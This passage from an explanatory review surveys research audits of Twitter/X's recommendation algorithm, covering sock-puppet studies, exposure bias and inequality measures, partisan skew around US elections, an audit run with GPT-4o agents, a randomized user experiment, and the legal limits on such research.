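Later work has not settled the matter either. *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025) reports a small rightward shift in the algorithmic feed around the 2022 US midterms. In *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, however, right-leaning accounts' gains disappeared after controls for posting style, verification and attention from Musk.

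### Popular tweets and popular accounts

Bartley and colleagues found that tweets in the personalized timeline had more likes than those in the chronological one, which can happen even if Twitter doesn't favor popular accounts. Suppose a news outlet with a million followers posts 50 tweets a day and one of them gets many likes. A ranked feed that shows only that tweet will have more likes per tweet than a chronological feed, but the outlet will take up less of the ranked feed.

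The volunteers' timelines suggest that Twitter's ranking in 2023 worked somewhat like this. Bouchaud and colleagues defined the amplification of a given kind of account as its share of the friends' tweets that volunteers were shown, compared with its share of all the tweets the friends had posted.

| Friends' accounts | Amplification of their tweets | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Under 576 followers | +97.5% | 34.7% to 182.7% |
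| Over 110,000 followers | −9.8% | −16.9% to −2.9% |
| Under 1.4 tweets a week | +162.4% | 45.5% to 318.7% |
| Over 10 tweets a day | −21.8% | −25.3% to −17.9% |

A small account's tweet had a better chance of appearing than a large account's. However, tweets that nobody liked appeared 88.1% less often than expected from their share of the pool. Bouchaud and colleagues measured engagement several weeks after the tweets appeared, so the ranking may have kept some of these tweets from collecting likes.

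Tweets with the highest rates of replies per view appeared 97.4% less often than expected. Bouchaud and colleagues suggest that Twitter stopped recommending very popular tweets to promote newer ones. Some of the tweets with the highest rates may also have had very few views. A single reply gives a tweet seen by only 50 people a reply rate of 2%, and the top group began at 1.67%.

Inequality rose despite the help for small accounts. The Gini coefficient averaged 0.72 for the number of tweets that the volunteers' friends posted and 0.83 for the number that the volunteers saw. The two results are compatible because amplification measures a tweet's chance of being shown, whereas the Gini coefficient compares friends' total numbers of tweets. If one friend posts 100 tweets and the feed shows 20, while another posts 2 and the feed shows 1, the first friend has an amplification of −3% and the second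 has 143%, but the first still supplies 20 of the 21 tweets shown.

The rise from 0.72 to 0.83 also does not measure what ranking adds to a chronological feed. Bouchaud and colleagues compared what volunteers saw with everything the accounts they followed had posted over two weeks, including tweets from hours when the volunteer was asleep or offline. The average volunteer followed 682 accounts, too many for almost anyone to read in full. Reading only some of the tweets raises the coefficient even without ranking, as happened with the chronological feeds in the simulation of audit settings.

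Which baseline to use depends on the question. Everything a user's friends posted describes well what the user signed up for, and the chronological feed is what the user would have read without Twitter's ranking. Bandy and Diakopoulos tried both baselines for their own puppets and found them practically indistinguishable, but the two may differ for a person who follows many more accounts or reads less at each visit.

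In *Measuring disparate outcomes of content recommendation algorithms with distributional inequality metrics* (2022), Lazovich and colleagues at Twitter applied economists' measures of inequality, including the Gini coefficient, to the exposure that authors received across the platform. They concluded that these measures could help identify which of Twitter's recommendation algorithms contributed most to skewed outcomes. Exposure can be highly unequal among authors even when individual feeds don't favor anyone. If every user saw exactly one tweet a day from each account they followed, an author with a million followers would still get 25,000 times as many views as one with 40.

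### Engagement and divisive content

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) asked people whether they wanted the tweets that ranking selected, which none of the measures above captures. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users, whose browsers collected the first ten tweets of the personalized timeline before the user could see them. At the same moment, the researchers retrieved the ten newest tweets from the accounts the user followed. Participants then rated all the tweets from both timelines, mixed together in random order.

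The personalized tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets. They were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations each. Participants felt worse about the other side after reading them, by 0.17 standard deviations. "Partisan" here means far from the center in either direction, so the result doesn't show whether Twitter favored the left or the right. It is also compatible with the low amplification of extreme parties in Huszár and colleagues' data, since most angry tweets about politics do not come from legislators.

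Overall, participants liked the personalized tweets very slightly better than the chronological ones (0.06), but they liked the personalized political tweets less than the chronological political ones (−0.18). Twitter's internal tests had found that ranking made people spend more time on the platform, so engagement was a poor guide to which political tweets these users said they wanted to see.

The participants were younger and more Democratic than the Twitter users in a national survey, and the study captured only the top of the feed at a single moment. Milli and colleagues also had GPT-4, a language model, label the tweets' content. Its labels gave similar results, which makes it less likely that the participants' politics produced the differences.

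Ranking tweets by what people say they want would not necessarily have made their feeds more balanced. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked each participant's 20 or so tweets by stated preference, anger and hostility fell. But hostility fell almost entirely because readers saw fewer attacks on their own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common.

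## Follow-up work and newer audits of X, 2024 to 2026

Bartley and Lerman extended the 2020 audit with Keith Burghardt, a colleague at the Information Sciences Institute. They ran more sock puppets for longer and built simulations in which they controlled the ranking. Other researchers audited the platform around two US elections, and one team ran a randomized experiment on X's users.

### Thirty accounts over ten months

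Bartley's web summary, *Auditing Algorithmic Bias on Twitter*, describes the larger audit, in which about 30 sock puppets ran for ten months in 2021 and 2022. They all followed the same accounts. Earlier research had labeled half of these accounts pro-science and half anti-science. Unlike the passive puppets of 2020, these puppets liked tweets, some at random, some favoring pro-science friends and some favoring anti-science friends. Half of each group used the personalized timeline and half the chronological one.

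This separates the effect of the timeline from the effect of the user's behavior. Likes should not change what a chronological feed contains, so the three chronological groups should have seen much the same mix of friends. On the personalized timeline, puppets that liked pro-science tweets had the same friends as puppets that liked anti-science ones, so a consistent difference between their feeds would show that the ranking responds to likes. The random likers show how the ranking treats an active user with no preference. If their personalized feeds were 60% pro-science and their chronological feeds 50%, a preference in their likes could not explain the difference.

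The statistics also improve with thirty accounts split equally into six groups of five. Chance alone would make all five personalized puppets in a comparison score higher than all five chronological ones, or all five lower, only 2 times in 252, or 0.8%. But all the puppets followed the same accounts, so having more puppets did not make those accounts more typical of Twitter.

Bartley, Burghardt and Lerman published the audit in 2024 as a workshop paper, *Auditing Exposure Bias on Social Media for a Healthier Online Discourse*. Bartley writes in the web summary that the design allowed firmer conclusions about who appears in users' timelines, but does not give the findings.

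### When a rare trait looks common

The larger audit measured what kind of people got places in a feed, whereas the 2020 study measured how unevenly the feed divided those places among friends. Bartley and Lerman (2024), in *RTs ≠ Endorsements*, define exposure bias as a systematic distortion in how common something appears within a social network. It can arise from whom a user follows, which of those accounts post, or which posts the feed shows. The simplest measure is a trait's average share in what users see minus its true share.

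In a hypothetical network of ten users who each follow three others, only Ana and Ben hold a certain opinion, so its true share is 20%. The other eight users each follow Ana, Ben and one person who doesn't hold it, so they see it in two of their three friends. Ana and Ben each follow the other and two people who don't hold it, so they see it in one of their three friends. The average across all ten users is 60%, and the exposure bias is that average minus the true share, 0.60 − 0.20 = +0.40.

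Lerman, Xiaoran Yan and Xin-Zeng Wu called this the "majority illusion" in a 2016 paper. It arises because Ana and Ben have nine followers each, while the average user has three. Bartley and Lerman use the degree-attribute correlation to measure how far a trait goes together with having many followers:

$$r = \frac{p\,(m_1 - m)}{s_t\,s_f}$$

Here $p$ is the share of users with the trait, $m_1$ is their average number of followers, $m$ is the average for all users, and $s_t$ and $s_f$ are the standard deviations of the trait and of follower counts. If the other eight users have one or two followers each, the correlation in the example is about 0.99.

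Even without ranking, a feed that showed every friend equally often would have a Gini coefficient of zero and still make a minority opinion look like the majority's. Ranking can make this worse, for example if a feed with room for only two friends shows the eight users just Ana and Ben, or better, if it shows them one of the two and the person who disagrees.

### Simulated feeds that disagree

Bartley, Burghardt and Lerman (2024), in *Bias Reduction in Social Networks through Agent-Based Simulations*, tested five ways of ranking tweets on a simulated network of about 173,000 users. They tracked what 5,599 of those users saw over 36 simulated hours. Users liked 20% of the tweets they saw from people who shared their value of an invented yes-or-no trait, and 5% of the other tweets they saw. The rankings were random order, newest first, two deep-learning recommenders, and a "greedy" rule that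 picked tweets to keep the correlation described above close to zero.

Random order and the greedy rule had the least exposure bias. The deep-learning feeds underrepresented the trait. They also tended to have the highest Gini coefficients, while random and chronological feeds had the lowest. These Gini differences are in the same direction as the 2020 audit's inequality result, though the simulated feeds also included friends of friends.

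The paper nevertheless concludes that deep-learning methods tend to "minimize perception bias". The results support this only if the lowest score counts as the least biased. A score of −0.05 is lower than +0.01 but further from zero, and a feed distorts the picture whether it hides a minority or exaggerates its presence.

The group's other simulations rank the feeds differently again. *Evaluating content exposure bias in social networks* (Bartley, Burghardt and Lerman, 2023) found significantly less exposure bias in popularity-ranked feeds than in chronological ones. *Measuring the echo chamber phenomenon through exposure bias* (2024), by the same researchers, found more exposure bias in several kinds of personalized feed than in either of those. These two results are compatible, since a popularity ranking need not be personalized. The results conflict on deep-learning feeds. *Impacts of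 Personalization on Social Network Exposure* (2025), also by the same three, found that "simpler algorithmic feeds" were the most biased and that deep-learning, chronological and popularity-sorted feeds were less biased.

Differences in set-up are probably part of the explanation. *Impacts of Personalization on Social Network Exposure* used a fixed stock of archived tweets, whereas the recommenders in the agent-based model were retrained every simulated hour on users' new likes, which could narrow the feed. The archival study also found that exposure bias depends on session length and on the degree-attribute correlation, so two papers that set these differently could rank the same feeds differently. In the agent-based model, the researchers assigned the trait at random, so people with it had no more followers on average than anyone else, which removes the main cause of the majority illusion.

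The greedy rule would be awkward to use in practice because a platform would have to know which users have the trait. If the trait is a political opinion or an ethnicity, the platform would have to label users by it.

### 120 accounts in the 2024 election

Emilio Ferrara, another of the four researchers behind the 2020 audit, audited X again with Jinyi Ye and Luca Luceri for *Auditing Political Exposure Bias*, published in 2025. Their 120 sock puppets collected 9.79 million tweets from personalized timelines between October 2 and November 19, 2024. Thirty followed left-leaning news outlets and Democratic politicians, thirty followed right-leaning outlets and Republican politicians, thirty followed a balanced mix, and thirty followed no one. None of them liked or clicked on anything. Among the puppets that followed anyone, 56% to 62% of the tweets came from accounts they did not follow.

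Ye and colleagues measured exposure inequality among the recommended accounts and found an average Gini coefficient above 0.45. It was highest for the right-leaning puppets, followed by the balanced, the left-leaning and those that followed nobody, and all differences between groups were statistically significant. They compare their result with a coefficient of about 0.6 to 0.7 for exposure to friends' tweets. They attribute that figure to the 2020 audit but don't say which timeline it describes. They conclude that inequality is similar inside and outside a user's network.

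The two figures are hard to compare. Ye and colleagues gave more weight to tweets near the top of the feed, where readers are more likely to see them. In a session of 500 tweets, the hundredth tweet has about 30% of the weight of the first, and the three-hundredth has about 3%. Even if all 500 came from different accounts, these weights alone would produce a Gini coefficient of about 0.67 for that session. Over six weeks, the positions average out for accounts that appear often, but not for accounts that appear once or twice. Friends who never appear in the feed can also be counted, which raises the coefficient, but strangers who never appear are not. The ranking of the four groups is therefore more useful than their exact coefficients.

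The puppets that followed nobody got a feed that leaned right. Among the 20 accounts they saw most, right-leaning accounts got 30% of the exposure and left-leaning accounts got 13%. Among the top 100, the gap was smaller, at 31% to 21%. These puppets had randomly chosen interests and no history, so their behavior cannot explain the lean. But there is no neutral baseline to compare the feed with. If right-leaning accounts posted more on X that autumn, or drew more likes, a ranking that ignored politics could have produced the same result.

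Ye and colleagues compared the partisan puppets' feeds with those of the balanced puppets. Both left- and right-leaning puppets saw more of the accounts that agreed with them and less of their opponents. Among the amplified accounts, the average increase was 37% for left-leaning puppets and 30% for right-leaning ones. Many of these accounts belonged to commentators and influencers, whereas earlier studies had mostly looked at politicians and news outlets.

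### Where the audits agree on partisan skew

*The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* estimates how much of a timeline's partisan lean comes from the algorithm. Kayla Duskin and colleagues at the University of Washington created 20 passive accounts, two of which they had to drop because Twitter restricted them. In November 2022 they recorded the personalized and chronological timelines of the other 18 and scored the authors shown from −1 (left) to +1 (right). The average score was 0.12 further right in the personalized timeline than in the chronological one. It was 1.54 further right for accounts with right-leaning friends than for those with left-leaning friends, a difference about 13 times as large.

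For the left-leaning accounts, some of that shift may not have been partisan. Election tweets made up 31% of their chronological feeds but 25% of their personalized ones, and replacing political tweets with tweets about something else pulls the average toward zero. That can't explain why accounts with neutral or right-leaning friends also moved right.

Duskin and colleagues also looked at false or unsupported rumors about the election. At least one appeared in 14% of right-leaning accounts' chronological sessions and 28% of their personalized ones, with no significant change for the other groups. The personalized timeline showed every group fewer links to unreliable sites, mostly because it showed far fewer links of any kind. Their share of all links rose from 4% on the chronological timeline to 9% on the personalized one for left-leaning accounts, and from 11% to 20% for neutral accounts,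 though the 9% is only 14 links out of 157.

In *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, Alexandros Efstratiou and colleagues examined which accounts gained visibility in Twitter's personalized feeds compared with chronological ones. They used feeds that Milli and colleagues had collected from volunteers in February 2023, and matched 188 right-leaning participants with 188 similar left-leaning ones. Elon Musk's account appeared in the chronological feeds of 94 of these 376 people and in the personalized feeds of 179. Most of the other accounts that gained heavily belonged to provocateurs and influencers, while those that lost visibility included the Associated Press, the *New York Times* and *The Onion*.

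Right-leaning accounts gained visibility overall, among both Democrats and Republicans. They also posted a larger share of tweets that stirred up conflict (30%, compared with 22% for left-leaning accounts), and Musk had replied to or retweeted 99 of them, about twice as many as expected by chance. The right's gain disappeared with controls, but being left-leaning still predicted a loss of visibility compared with neutral accounts.

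The controls also don't rule out a role for politics. If Musk replied to people because of their politics, his attention was one way politics affected visibility. Musk may also have replied to accounts because the ranking had already made them prominent. Efstratiou and colleagues present their work as a description rather than a test of causes.

Wang and colleagues found somewhat different results when they studied the news shown to real users. They had 243 crowdworkers install software that recorded their timelines, then switched them between the personalized and chronological timelines. The personalized timeline showed less news, and its news came from less extreme and slightly more trustworthy sources. Ye and colleagues suggest that their finding of like-minded recommendations may reflect a change in X's algorithm. The studies also looked at different things, and a feed can show less extreme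 news outlets and more combative commentators at the same time.

The audits agree on a modest shift toward right-leaning accounts after October 2022 and a fall in links and traditional news. The most likely causes are rewards for provocative posts, Musk's prominence and the demotion of news. Demoting outlets with mostly left-leaning readers would look like a loss for the left even if the ranking ignored politics. But the demotion of news is probably not the whole explanation, because left-leaning accounts in the volunteers' feeds still lost ground after controls for verification and how often they posted links.

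### AI agents as audit accounts

None of these audits separates the effect of a user's profile from the effect of their behavior. A 60-year-old and a 25-year-old get different feeds partly because X can see or guess their ages and partly because they click on different things. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, by Alessandro Morosini and colleagues, separates the two effects by giving accounts the same behavior but different profiles.

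The researchers wrote 14 personas, each with an age, gender, race, education, home city and political type based on survey data. They ran 80 accounts for each persona. A language model, GPT-4o, read each tweet in character and chose whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or move on. Twenty of the 80 accounts had a profile that matched the persona, and the others differed in one respect: 20 in the date of birth, 20 in the gender suggested by the name and 20 in the location suggested by the internet address. The model's instructions were the same for all 80, so a consistent difference between these groups shows how X responds to the profile. That difference includes knock-on effects, because an account that is shown different tweets will like different tweets. The 1,120 accounts browsed both timelines from November 5 to 28, 2024.

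| Content | Share of chronological feed | Change in personalized feed | Left-leaning agents | Right-leaning agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 38.0% | +14.2% | +18.1% | +8.7% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1%* | −1.4%* | −17.0% |
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% | +80.3% | −4.0%* |
| Polarizing | 14.0% | +32.3% | +36.9% | +25.8% |
| From authors with many followers | 64.5% | +3.4%* | −11.0% | +38.4% |

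*The 95% confidence interval includes zero.

The percentages are relative changes, so right-leaning tweets rose from about 15% of the feed to about 18%. The last row relates to the 2020 audit's finding about popular tweets. On average, the personalized timeline did not clearly favor authors with many followers, but there was a large increase for right-leaning agents and a decrease for left-leaning ones.

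Left-leaning agents got more right-leaning tweets in their personalized feeds than in their chronological feeds, whereas Ye and colleagues' left-leaning puppets got fewer right-leaning accounts than balanced puppets did. Both results can be true because their baselines differ. If right-leaning tweets made up 5% of a left-leaning user's chronological feed, 6% of that user's personalized feed and 15% of a balanced user's personalized feed, the first comparison would show an increase of a fifth and the second a large reduction.

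Changing the profile had little effect on average. Of 18 average effects, two were significant at the 5% level, and neither remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Results for single personas varied more. Of 252 effects, 26 were significant at the 5% level, about twice the 13 expected by chance, and they pointed in different directions. Morosini and colleagues treat this part as exploratory. The profile comparison doesn't require the agents to imitate people perfectly, but the figures in the table depend on what GPT-4o liked.

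### A randomized experiment on X's users

Sock-puppet audits cannot show whether a feed changes people's minds. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* by randomly assigning active American users to one of the two timelines for seven weeks in 2023. There were 4,965 participants, according to Nature Asia.

Gauthier and colleagues report that people who moved from the chronological to the personalized timeline used X more and became somewhat more conservative on current issues. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation and immigration, and 5.5 points more likely to call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Moving from the personalized to the chronological timeline had no comparable effect. Neither move changed which party people identified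 with. The University of St.Gallen suggests that party identification may take longer than a few weeks to shift.

The personalized timeline promoted conservative posts, demoted traditional media, and led users to follow conservative activists. Gauthier and colleagues found that users kept following these accounts after the algorithm was turned off, which may explain the asymmetry.

Audits that compare real users' algorithmic and chronological timelines can understate what the algorithm has done over the years. A chronological timeline contains whatever the user's friends post, and if the algorithm influenced whom the user followed, some of its effect is already in the baseline. Sock puppets whose friends the researchers chose do not have this problem.

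A later modeling study, *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026), estimates that without algorithmic curation users would engage less on average but would spread their engagement more evenly over the opinion leaders they already follow. This resembles the 2020 audit's finding about friends, although it concerns what people respond to rather than what they see. The model also assumes that a chronological feed shows only leaders whom the user has already retweeted.

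### What the rules allow

X's terms of service have banned scraping without the company's written consent since 2023. Morosini and colleagues spaced out their agents' actions to resemble human browsing and automated the recovery of locked accounts. They consulted a law clinic and cite the US case *Sandvig v. Barr*, which they describe as allowing researchers to violate platforms' terms. The 2020 ruling held only that breaking a website's terms is not in itself a crime under the federal computer fraud law, so platforms can still close accounts or sue for breach of contract.

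Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets researchers get data from very large platforms to study systemic risks in the EU. Researchers who meet certain conditions can get data that is already public, and those whom a national regulator has vetted can request internal data. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly because its terms of service barred eligible researchers from collecting public data themselves.

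Neither route clearly covers a sock-puppet audit. A personalized timeline is visible only to the account that receives it, so it probably doesn't count as public data. Vetted researchers could ask X for records of what it showed to real users. Those records would be better evidence than a few dozen puppets can provide, but the researchers would depend on X to supply them in full. An audit of an American election would also have to show a connection to risks in Europe.
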